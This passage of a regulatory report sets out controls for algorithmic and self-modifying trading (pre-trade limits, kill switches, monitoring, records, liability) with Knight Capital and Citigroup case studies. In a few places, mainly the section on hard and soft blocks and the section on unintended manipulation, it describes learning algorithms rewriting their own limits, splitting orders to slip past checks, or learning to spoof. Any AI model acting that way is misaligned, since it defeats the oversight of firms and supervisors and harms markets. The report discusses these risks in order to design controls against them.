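| Maximum message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | A quote that the algorithm revises thousands of times a second |
| Repeated execution throttle | Further use of a strategy that has already run a set number of times | A program that keeps starting the same purchase |

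The value and volume limits catch different errors. An order for a million shares at one cent each is worth only €10,000, while an order for 1,000 shares at €2,000 each is worth €2 million.

A price collar must apply both to single orders and over a period of time. Otherwise, an algorithm that kept every bid within 5% of the last price could push a share from €10.00 to €12.76 in five steps.

The controls also apply to market makers' quotes, and a firm may not rely solely on the exchange's own checks. ESMA accepts that a firm may omit a control that does not suit a particular strategy, or whose purpose another control already achieves, but the firm should justify the omission in its annual self-assessment. This guidance followed a 2024 review of pre-trade controls by ESMA and national authorities, prompted by the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had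 such controls, but their practices often differed and were not always robust.

### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block warns the trader, who can then decide to continue. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory under RTS 6 and strongly recommends soft ones.

ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders also must not be able to get around the limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Any change to the limit should involve risk management and compliance staff.

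A soft block has a lower threshold, so it warns the trader before an order reaches the hard limit. ESMA recommends that overriding it take some effort, such as entering the order again. This works when a person enters the order, but an algorithm that sends hundreds of orders a second cannot wait for an answer to each warning. Its soft blocks are mainly an early alarm for the monitoring staff.

ESMA also suggests writing hard limits into the algorithm's own code where possible. This is riskier for a self-modifying algorithm, because it may be able to rewrite those limits. A reinforcement-learning program might also learn to split its orders because smaller ones get through. FMSB describes a safer arrangement, with controls "outside the AI layer" that check every order before it reaches the market. The firm can keep a second limit inside the algorithm, but the outer one should be in a program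 that the algorithm cannot change or bypass.

### When every order is within its limit

Suppose the Amsterdam firm wants to buy 100,000 shares. An execution algorithm splits this parent order into child orders of 1,000 shares each. Because of a fault, the algorithm does not register its purchases and gets stuck in a loop, sending 500 child orders a second. The maximum order volume is 10,000 shares, so every child order passes.

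RTS 6 allows up to five seconds for a real-time alert. By then the algorithm has sent orders for

500 × 1,000 × 5 = 2,500,000 shares

At €10 each, the 2.5 million shares are worth €25 million instead of the intended €1 million. If a trader needs another 30 seconds to understand the alert and stop the algorithm, the total reaches 17.5 million shares.

A cumulative cap of 100,000 shares would stop the algorithm after 100 orders, or 0.2 seconds. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to both the parent order and each child order, and to check the running total of child orders against the parent. A message limit alone would be much less effective. If it let through 200 orders a second, the algorithm could still send orders for a million shares in five seconds.

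A market maker has no parent order to compare with, but it can cap the total quantity it buys and sells over, say, ten seconds. A limit on its net position would miss a loop that alternately buys and sells 1,000 shares. The cap also has to include orders that have not yet traded. RTS 6 requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. Otherwise, an algorithm sending 500 orders a second could send another 250 during a half-second wait for the exchange to confirm a trade.

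### Setting limits for learned signals

A trading signal is a value, such as a price forecast, that prompts an algorithm to trade. ESMA tells firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their pre-trade limits. It mentions signals from reinforcement learning, deep learning, neural networks and generative AI. Conventional trading programs often turn these signals into orders without human intervention. ESMA expects each firm to document its method for setting limits and support it with quantitative data, but does not prescribe a limit or a formula.

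An algorithm can place much larger orders than its past trading suggests. Suppose it buys 1,000 shares for every cent by which it expects the price to rise. Its forecasts have never exceeded three cents, so it has never ordered more than 3,000 shares. Then a language model that reads the news misinterprets a headline, the forecast jumps to 40 cents and the algorithm tries to buy 40,000 shares. A limit of 50,000 shares would not stop this order, though it would have looked safe because no earlier order had come near it. The firm should test its limits with extreme, missing and contradictory signals, and could also cap the forecast.

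FMSB's members know of no direct use of generative AI in trading, but its illustration describes a currency dealer that uses language models to turn news and analysts' reports into signals, several steps before any trade. ESMA's guidance also covers this indirect use.

Limits also need updating as markets change. ESMA considers it good practice to measure the effect of the firm's orders on the market during the day and adjust the limits accordingly. Automatic adjustment is risky if the algorithm's behaviour is also changing. Suppose the maximum order size is five times the previous month's average, and the algorithm's orders grow by 10% a month. The limit will then more than triple in a year, although nobody has decided to take more risk. An outer limit that only people can change would prevent this.

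### Watching the trading in real time

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and risk management, or another independent control function, to monitor it in real time. The independent monitors may work for an outside company, but they must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA does not regard the head of the trading desk as independent, and it considers that an IT department lacks the powers and tools for the role.

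The five-second deadline applies only to the alert, and staff must respond to it "as soon as possible". Supervisors and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. Depending on the fault, the staff might stop the algorithm trading one share, switch it off entirely or withdraw the firm from the market.

A self-modifying algorithm can change its behaviour and still stay within fixed limits, so a firm can also set alerts for departures from the behaviour it tested. If an algorithm normally cancels 60% of its orders within three seconds and the share rises to 85% after retraining, the firm should find out why.

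The firm must also track its exposure continuously and compare its own records with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses. If those records are supplied in real time, the firm must compare them in real time. This comparison would reveal the fault in the loop example, because the exchange's records would include purchases that the algorithm had failed to register.

### Kill functionality

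Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it could not stop one algorithm without stopping the others. Compliance staff must at all times have access to this kill functionality or be able to contact someone who does.

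ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer to a question about the rule, allows a firm to use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button. But one decision by the firm must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset of them, at once.

Cancelling orders does not stop an algorithm, which may immediately send new ones. A firm should normally block new orders before cancelling the existing ones. RTS 6 covers shutting down the algorithm separately, as part of a firm's business continuity plans.

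If a supplier runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to have a contractual right to stop it without the supplier's consent. That right is of little use if only the supplier can operate the switch, so the firm should send all orders through a gateway that it controls.

### The American market access rule

Rule 15c3-5 also requires limits and supervision, but places the duty on the broker. The broker's controls must reject orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. They must also block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital threshold. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, adds that surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

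Under the rule, human approval can almost never replace automatic limits. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the non-binding views of SEC staff, says manual checks are enough only if people handle an order entirely by hand. If any electronic system helps to execute the order, the broker needs automated controls.

Unlike RTS 6, the American rule does not expressly require kill functionality, alerts within five seconds or monitoring by both a trader and an independent function. It is more explicit about duplicate orders and a total threshold for the whole firm, though RTS 6 also requires market and credit limits based on a firm's capital.

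The Amsterdam firm's New York broker can change the limits during the day, so the algorithm must handle sudden order rejections. A firm using direct electronic access in the EU can face similar rejections, because the broker must check every client order with its own controls, even if the client has already checked it.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

The two accidents described here show how human control can fail, although neither involved a learning algorithm. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault in its order router, a program that split parent orders into child orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the causes back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

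In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, or switch, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check the work. When orders with that flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping.

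Knight had about 90 minutes' warning. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, the router turned 212 parent orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 of these companies, the share price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

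Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to the router. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

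The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the account's own limit would have taken effect in about a second.

Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

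Knight's staff were therefore supervising the trading, but they lacked the information and instructions to intervene effectively. A firm should decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown, so that staff can stop trading without first finding the cause. The failed repair also matters for self-modifying algorithms, because returning to an earlier version is itself a change. A firm that plans to restore last week's model in an emergency should regularly test that the model still works with current data and software.

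Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC also criticised Knight for reacting too narrowly to earlier errors. In October 2011, one of Knight's desks lost nearly $7.5 million after accidentally using test data to set live quotes, and Knight fixed that problem without reviewing its controls more broadly.

### The Citigroup error, May 2022

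On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client trade. One of the trader's usual tools was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the sale directly into an order system, typing 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value in dollars. This created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion (FCA, *Final Notice*, 2024).

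A missing data feed hid the mistake. Without a price for the index, the system used −1, so the field the trader checked displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

At 08:56 the system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The warning about the basket's total value didn't help, because it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. Hard blocks stopped 58 of the orders. A final window showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

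The orders went to an execution algorithm that split them up for sale over the rest of the day. Automatic controls suspended many of them as trading began.

| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading system | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | $163 billion |
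| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The team that normally monitored these orders was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. When the market fell, the covering desk's staff called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. A third team was responsible for independent monitoring, but the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that its system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

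The trader discovered the error at 09:07 on a separate screen that showed the desk's overall risk. It showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million when it should have shown a long position of about $1.1 billion. The trader cancelled the orders at 09:10 after several attempts, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The share sales coincided with a flash crash. Nasdaq Stockholm (2024) found that the main indices fell by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, and recovered after roughly seven minutes. It identified Citigroup's European subsidiary as the major seller and fined it 6 million kronor. The FCA and PRA fined the London firm a total of £61.6 million.

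The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup had used one on its New York desk since 2013 but had not introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

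In this case a person approved the trade twice. The automatic controls were badly incomplete but still stopped or suspended over 90% of the basket by value. The trader eventually caught the error by comparing the actual risk with the expected risk. A supervisor of a self-modifying algorithm needs the same kind of independent comparison, because a screen that shows only the algorithm's own figures may repeat its error.

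### Too many warnings and too much trust

The PRA found Citigroup's warnings weak because traders could easily "click through" them. Reading all 711 at two seconds each would have taken almost 24 minutes. The window mixed 65 warnings about hard blocks with hundreds of less serious ones. A single line giving the basket's total value would probably have been more effective.

Citigroup had a similar problem in 2018, when its monitoring system presented alerts in sequence without ranking them by size or urgency, and staff missed one until it was too late to act. Ranking alerts helps, but the filter on 2 May 2022 created the opposite risk, because staff who see only eight alerts may reasonably conclude that little is wrong.

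FMSB's warning that traders may come to over-rely on AI-generated summaries also applies to simpler aids, such as the one familiar field the Citigroup trader relied on. Enforcement notices seldom mention traders who stop a mistake in time, so these accidents cannot show how often human supervision works, but they do show that having several teams on duty is weak evidence of effective control.

A firm could measure this more directly by inserting simulated faults into the monitoring system without warning staff, then recording how many they notice and how long they take to respond. It should also use the statistics on pre-trade controls that ESMA expects firms to collect. If traders override 99% of the soft blocks, either the thresholds are too low or nobody takes the warnings seriously.

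### When stopping an algorithm does harm

Stopping an algorithm leaves its positions in place. Suppose the Amsterdam firm has bought 50,000 shares at €10, and its hedging algorithm has sold futures against half of them when a fault triggers the kill functionality. This cancels the remaining futures orders and leaves the firm with 25,000 unhedged shares worth €250,000. An 8% fall, like the one in Sweden in May 2022, would cost it €20,000.

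RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. ESMA similarly recommends gradual procedures in its 2017 answer. A firm with a self-modifying algorithm has several options short of a complete stop.

| Action | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Learning and retraining | Trading with the current version |
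| Allow only trades that reduce positions | New risk | Hedging and closing positions |
| Stop one algorithm and cancel its orders | That algorithm's trading | Other algorithms, with the existing positions |
| Cancel everything and block new orders | All trading | Exposure to every existing position |

Freezing the model is useful when a new version begins to drift, but it would not stop a loop. The hedging algorithm can safely keep running only if it does not share the quoting algorithm's fault. If both use the same faulty forecast, the firm needs a simpler hedging program with fixed rules, or a trader who can hedge by hand.

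A sudden stop can also affect other traders, especially if many market makers withdraw at once. Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* quotes a director at the wealth manager Mirabaud who blamed the 2022 flash crash more on "all the algorithms and stops that were triggered" than on the original mistake. This is one participant's opinion, and it is more about automatic selling than about firms switching off their algorithms. Knight and Citigroup both lost money because they stopped too late, so the risk of disruption is a poor reason to delay a shutdown, though it does justify careful preparation.

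Restarting is also risky. In the 2018 incident, a Citigroup client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk noticed only the rejected purchase, split it up and sent an order for 2 million shares without the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

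A self-modifying algorithm may have learned from the faulty trades, so the firm should restart it from the last tested version, with lower limits at first. The firm should also keep the incident data out of training until staff have reviewed it.

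## Keeping records and naming the people responsible

A supervisor often asks about a suspicious order months after it reached the market. By then a self-modifying algorithm may have changed many times, so the answer depends on the firm's records. They have to show which algorithm sent the order, which version was running, how the firm had trained it, what data it had at that moment, which limits applied and who had approved it. Binding rules require detailed records of the order but few records of the model.

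### Order records and clocks

MiFIR, the regulation that accompanies MiFID II, requires investment firms to keep data on all their orders and transactions for five years. High-frequency firms must also record each order immediately after sending it, in a format that the European Commission set out in RTS 6. The format covers the instrument, the price, the quantity, the time of the decision to trade, and a code for the person or algorithm responsible. It has no field for the version of a model or for the forecast behind the order.

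According to ESMA's *Record-keeping obligations of HFT firms* (2017), high-frequency firms had to timestamp these records to the microsecond, while records of other algorithmic trading had to be timestamped to the millisecond. Those limits came from Delegated Regulation 2017/574. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* reports that the EU repealed that regulation from 2 March 2026 and replaced it with Delegated Regulation 2025/1155. The current limits are in the newer regulation.

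A precise timestamp can still be inaccurate. The old rules let a high-frequency firm's clock differ from official time by up to 100 microseconds, so two firms' clocks could disagree by up to 200. If their orders arrived 150 microseconds apart, an investigator could not tell from the firms' own records which came first. This matters when a firm claims that its algorithm cancelled a bid in response to someone else's order.

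### Algorithm identifiers in transaction reports

EU firms also report completed trades to their regulator, in a format set by RTS 22, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016). Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. According to a text on the legal database Better Regulation, Field 59 identifies whoever chose the venue or other conditions of execution. The Commission wanted this information because whoever makes these choices may be responsible for market abuse.

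A firm trading with its own money must almost always fill in field 57 of its transaction reports, according to Better Regulation's *Investment decision within the firm Field*. Field 59 appears in every report, with the code "NORE" if a client or another outsider made the decision (Better Regulation's *Execution within the firm field*). Transaction reports do not include orders that never traded, so a spoofer's cancelled bid appears only in the order records of the firm and the exchange.

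The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, the British copy of the rule, requires an algorithm's identifier to be unique for each set of code or trading strategy and unique over time, and requires the firm to use it consistently.

Retraining changes a model's weights but usually leaves the code and the strategy as they were, so on the most natural reading of the rules, the firm may keep the same identifier. If it retrains after each trading day, that identifier will cover about 250 versions after a year and 1,250 after five. Two trades with the same identifier may come from versions that would have made opposite decisions in the same market.

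It is more practical for the firm to keep a stable identifier and separately log the exact time each version went live. The firm could instead issue a new identifier every night, but a supervisor following one strategy for a year would then have to piece together 250 codes.

Current reforms do not close this gap. ESMA decided in June 2025 not to propose changes to RTS 22 (RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025)). ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists optional fields that supervisors should treat as low priorities, but fields 57 and 59 are not among them. ESMA also wants to shorten the default period for correcting old reports from five years to three, while keeping the five-year duty to store records. A single EU reporting system could replace the present ones in the second half of 2031 at the earliest, according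 to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*.

From 3 April 2028, the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the number of fields in UK transaction reports from 65 to 52. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026) describes a new code, "NPEX", for the decision-maker fields in trading venues' reports, so at least those reports will keep the fields. The code shows that a person made the decision but doesn't identify that person.

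### American records and retention periods

American brokers and exchanges report orders in shares and listed options to the consolidated audit trail, a central database that the SEC required in 2012. The EU has no comparable database. The audit trail records each order's creation, any changes, and its execution or cancellation, even when several firms handle the order. But brokers' clocks may differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, so two brokers' clocks can disagree by 100 milliseconds, long enough for the looping algorithm from the previous section to send 50 orders. The database also doesn't track versions of models.

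Brokers must keep their own records too. Since 2023 they have been able to use an electronic system that logs every change to a record, along with who made it and when. Firms could usefully apply the same method to model files.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and transactions | EU investment firms | Five years |
| High-frequency orders in the RTS 6 format | EU high-frequency firms | Five years from submission |
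| Material changes to trading software | EU firms that trade by algorithm | None stated in RTS 6 |
| Records of algorithmic trading | UK firms | Five years |
| Order tickets | US brokers | Three years |
| Written description of market access controls | US brokers | Three years after last use |

The UK period comes from the FCA's *MAR Sch 1 Record keeping requirements*. RTS 6 gives no period for records of changes, but an EU firm should keep everything about a version for at least five years after that version's last order, so that the evidence explaining an order is kept at least as long as the order record.

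### The AFM's proposal for model records

RTS 6 requires a record of each material change, but a firm may decide that most retrainings are not material. In an exploratory study in April 2026, the AFM proposed minimum documentation covering model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective and human interventions. The proposal does not bind firms.

A record of objectives would show, for example, when the firm raised the deduction for a filled bid from €0.50 to €1. A log of interventions would show when staff paused the algorithm, overrode a warning or restored an earlier version. An investigator also needs the inputs behind individual orders, which the four items do not include.

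The AFM also writes that RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions. The text of RTS 6 is narrower, since Article 13 requires a surveillance system that can replay orders and transactions, which shows what an algorithm did but not why. The AFM could rely instead on MiFID II, which requires records sufficient for a supervisor to check compliance. A supervisor can hardly check whether an algorithm behaved as intended without knowing which version was running.

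If an outside company supplies the model or data, the firm needs access to that company's logs and to earlier versions of the model or data. The AFM adds that a language model's summary of past trading should not serve as evidence unless people have reviewed it and can trace it to the source data.

### Reconstructing one order

Suppose the Amsterdam firm's algorithm bids for 4,000 shares at 10:03:12 on 14 April 2026, sells 100 shares and cancels the bid three seconds later. In October the AFM asks why, and the firm has to work through six steps to answer.

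1. **From the order to the algorithm.** The order record contains the time and the identifier QUOTE07. The firm's kill functionality already depends on linking each order to an algorithm, so this step is usually straightforward. It fails if several algorithms share one identifier.

2. **From the algorithm to the version.** The release log shows that version 412 was live from 07:30 that day. A digital fingerprint confirms that the stored file is the one that ran. If the firm overwrites its weights every night, the investigation can go no further.

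3. **From the version to its training.** The training record lists the code, settings, reward and data, which ran from 12 January to 13 April. The investigator can check whether large bids had been profitable in that period. An instruction such as "use the last three months" is not enough, because it selects different data in October. The data supplier may also have corrected its history since April, so the firm needs its own copy.

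4. **The inputs at that moment.** Suppose version 412's price forecast comes from the two-feature regression with weights of 2 and 3. The firm's log shows inputs of 0.4 and −0.1, which give a weighted sum of 0.5 and a forecast rise. The exchange's record from a few milliseconds later shows a first input of only 0.1, which gives −0.1 and a forecast fall. An investigator who had only the exchange's data might wrongly conclude that version 412 could not have placed the bid. The firm must therefore record what the algorithm received, as well as its holdings and open orders.

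5. **The limits in force.** The maximum order size was 5,000 shares. Risk management had raised it from 3,000 on 2 April, and the old limit would have blocked the bid. RTS 6 expressly requires brokers that offer direct electronic access to record changes to their filters. For a firm's own limits, the duty depends on whether the change counts as material, and ESMA's briefing lists changed thresholds among its examples. A system that stores only the current limits would hide the increase.

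6. **The approval.** Version 412 went live automatically because it differed from version 398, the last tested version, in 3% of replayed situations, and the limit was 5%. A named manager had approved version 398 and the permitted range on 23 March. If the log gives the approver as "nightly job", nobody can establish who accepted the risk.

Storing every input can be expensive. An algorithm that makes 100 million decisions a day from 1,000 features of eight bytes each produces 800 gigabytes a day, or about 1,000 terabytes in five years. The firm could instead store the market messages it received and recalculate the features later. Even if it received 400 million messages of 50 bytes each every day, five years of messages would take only 25 terabytes. But the firm would also have to keep every old version of the code that calculates the features.

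### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with complete records, running version 412 again may not produce the same bid. A reinforcement-learning program that is still learning occasionally tries actions at random. To repeat its choice, the firm needs the random numbers the program used.

An algorithm that learns while trading changes between saved copies. If the firm saved the weights at 10:00 and the algorithm updated them once a second, it would have made 192 updates by 10:03:12. To recover the weights as they were at that moment, the firm would have to repeat all the updates in the same order and with the same data.

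Ordinary arithmetic can also cause differences. A standard 64-bit number holds only about 16 digits, so the order of the steps can change the result. A computer may calculate (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0 but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 as 1. The order may change from one run to the next on processors that work on many numbers at once, or when the software is updated. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change a trade when an algorithm buys at a forecast of 0.5000001 and not at 0.4999999.

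The firm should save the algorithm's original forecast and chosen action for each order, and rerun the algorithm to check those records when an order looks suspicious. It should also regularly rerun a sample of ordinary orders. If those reruns nearly always match the saved records but the rerun of the suspicious order does not, something may be wrong with that order's records.

### The annual self-assessment

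Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a firm to assess itself every year and produce a validation report. The assessment covers the firm's algorithms and strategies, governance and approvals, business continuity plans and overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. Risk management writes the report with help from technical staff and tells compliance about any deficiencies, which the firm must correct. Internal audit, if the firm has one, then audits the report, and senior management approves it.

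An annex lists criteria such as how many algorithms run in parallel, which inputs they rely on and how they depend on one another. ESMA explains that firms must take these criteria into account but do not have to "comply" with them.

The report should assess the retraining process as well as the version running in December, because the other 249 versions also traded during the year. Useful figures include the number of versions that went live automatically, the number that exceeded the permitted range, the largest difference from a tested version, and the share of sampled orders that the firm could reconstruct. If staff fail to reconstruct five out of 50 sampled orders, senior managers will learn much more about the firm's records from that result than from a statement that "record-keeping is adequate".

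### Who answers for the algorithm

The identifier in field 57 makes an algorithm "responsible" for a decision only for reporting purposes. RTS 6 requires clear lines of accountability, and the Commission also wants firms to avoid depending too heavily on one person or unit. A firm can meet both aims by giving each identifier an owner and a deputy and recording when each person held the role, since an owner may leave within months.

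Several people may have shaped a decision, including the developer, the trader and the manager who approved the range. When more than one person makes an investment decision, RTS 22 requires the firm to identify who had primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. The same approach would work for retraining and would prevent the firm from blaming whoever is convenient after an accident.

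The UK holds individuals responsible more directly. Finextra's *FCA publishes accountability rules for alorithmic and high-frequency traders* reports final rules for banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. Most other financial firms joined the regime in 2019. Senior managers need the regulator's approval and have a written statement of their responsibilities. The FCA can penalise a manager when the firm breaks a rule in their area, but it must show that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

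The firm must certify that less senior staff in certain roles are fit for the job, and renew the certificate annually. These roles include approving a trading algorithm or a material change to it, and monitoring whether it complies with the rules. An automatic release process cannot hold a certificate, so if the London subsidiary approves in advance a range within which an algorithm may change, it should certify the person who sets that range. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed moving the certification regime out of legislation so that regulators could redesign it.

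Since 2017, FINRA has required staff at US brokers to register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares. They and those who supervise this work day to day must pass an examination. The rule is written for significant modifications made by a person. When an algorithm modifies itself, the closest equivalent to that person is the developer who designed the retraining process. The market access rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the broker's controls comply with it.

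Under RTS 6, senior managers approve the self-assessment but face no comparable personal penalty. Still, a manager who has signed a report describing a weakness can hardly claim later that they didn't know about it.

### When nobody intended the manipulation

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. This part of the definition does not require intent, and the regulation expressly covers algorithmic strategies. In a 2011 case between the Dutch trading firm IMC and the AFM, the EU's Court of Justice held under the earlier directive that an artificial price did not have to last for any minimum time to count as manipulation.

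The Amsterdam firm could therefore have manipulated the market even if its algorithm learned to spoof without anyone knowing. The ban can also apply to people who took part in the decision to trade. It is unclear whether a manager who approved a range of versions took part in the decision to place a particular bid.

Intent matters more for punishment. EU law requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime only if someone committed it intentionally. Some countries also require fault for an administrative fine. German law, for example, requires intent or gross negligence.

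American law depends more on a person's state of mind. In futures markets, spoofing means placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. The main anti-fraud rule for shares requires intent to deceive, although many courts accept recklessness. In 2015, the trader Michael Coscia became the first person criminally convicted of spoofing. Prosecutors could prove his intent because his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that acted "like a decoy". A reinforcement-learning program could learn the same strategy without anyone asking for it.

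It can also be hard to hold a developer responsible for someone else's intent. In 2019 US prosecutors tried Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for the spoofer Navinder Sarao. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

Staff may become culpable once they learn what the algorithm is doing. If a manager keeps the algorithm running after ten surveillance alerts about large cancelled bids, a prosecutor could argue that the manager acted recklessly. Detailed logs can therefore incriminate a firm as well as protect it, which is a good reason not to leave record-keeping entirely to the firm's judgement.

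### Whether opaque algorithms weaken enforcement

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that "black box" trading can undermine market abuse law. Self-learning programs may discover manipulation or tacit collusion on their own. Traditional liability relies on proof of intent and causation, which are difficult to establish when nobody can explain or predict the program's decisions. This makes the threat of punishment less credible.

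Suppose manipulation earns a firm €100,000, the fine is €2 million, and the supervisor detects 20% of cases. If the supervisor can prove half of the cases it detects, the expected fine is 20% × 50% × €2 million = €200,000, so manipulation loses money on average. If opacity reduces the share it can prove to 20%, the expected fine falls to €80,000, less than the profit.

EU law can prohibit an order because of its effect, without proof of intent, so the argument applies more strongly to criminal cases and to the United States. Supervisors can also punish firms for poor controls. The SEC had to prove only that Knight Capital's safeguards were inadequate, not that the firm intended to disrupt the market. These penalties give firms a reason to test for manipulation, although they may be smaller than those for market abuse, and careful firms may avoid them altogether.

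Another reply is that algorithms can be easier to investigate than people. A trader may lie or forget, and nobody can replay the trader's decision with one fact changed. An investigator can replay an algorithm's decision that way if the firm has kept the version that made it and the inputs it used. This answers much of the objection about causation, but no current EU rule expressly requires firms to keep all of these records.

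Tacit collusion is harder to deal with because competition law generally requires an agreement or some coordination between firms, and the programs in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji had neither. A supervisor might argue that the resulting prices were artificial, but this use of market abuse law is largely untested. An investigator could therefore reconstruct every order and still find no clear breach.

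## What bank model-risk rules require

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to, how much capital to hold and what to trade. Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used, and banking supervisors expect banks to manage it in addition to following the market rules. Their guidance covers how to check the model itself, which RTS 6 barely addresses, and not just the trading system around it. Most of this guidance is for banks, so the Amsterdam firm, which trades with its own money, does not have to follow it but can use ideas from it.

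### Why banks have rules for models

In 2012 a unit of the American bank JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Early that year the unit had adopted a new model to estimate value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare days. The bank's reviewers approved the model even though it ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand.

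JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that one spreadsheet formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2% to 3%, the spreadsheet gave 1 / 5 = 20% instead of 1 / 2.5 = 40%. Bad trades caused the loss, not the formula, but the new model roughly halved the reported risk, which brought the unit back within its risk limit.

Even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if a bank misapplies it, according to the US banking agencies in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). For example, a model fitted to large companies' loans may fail on loans to small shops. The agencies also want banks to consider their models together, because models that share data or assumptions can go wrong at the same time.

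### The three parts of validation

Validation checks whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. US guidance has divided it into three parts since 2011: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, including its method, its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' tests. Someone checking JPMorgan's formula could have found the mistake before the model produced its first estimate.

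Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. Suppose a bank's model estimates that the bank will lose more than $10 million on 1% of trading days. Over 250 days, the bank should suffer about 2.5 such losses. If it suffers seven, the model is probably wrong, because seven or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time if the model were correct and each day's result were independent.

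The bank uses ongoing monitoring to check whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. A model that predicts how many customers will repay their mortgages early might be accurate for years and then fail when interest rates double. The bank should decide in advance how large an error will trigger a review.

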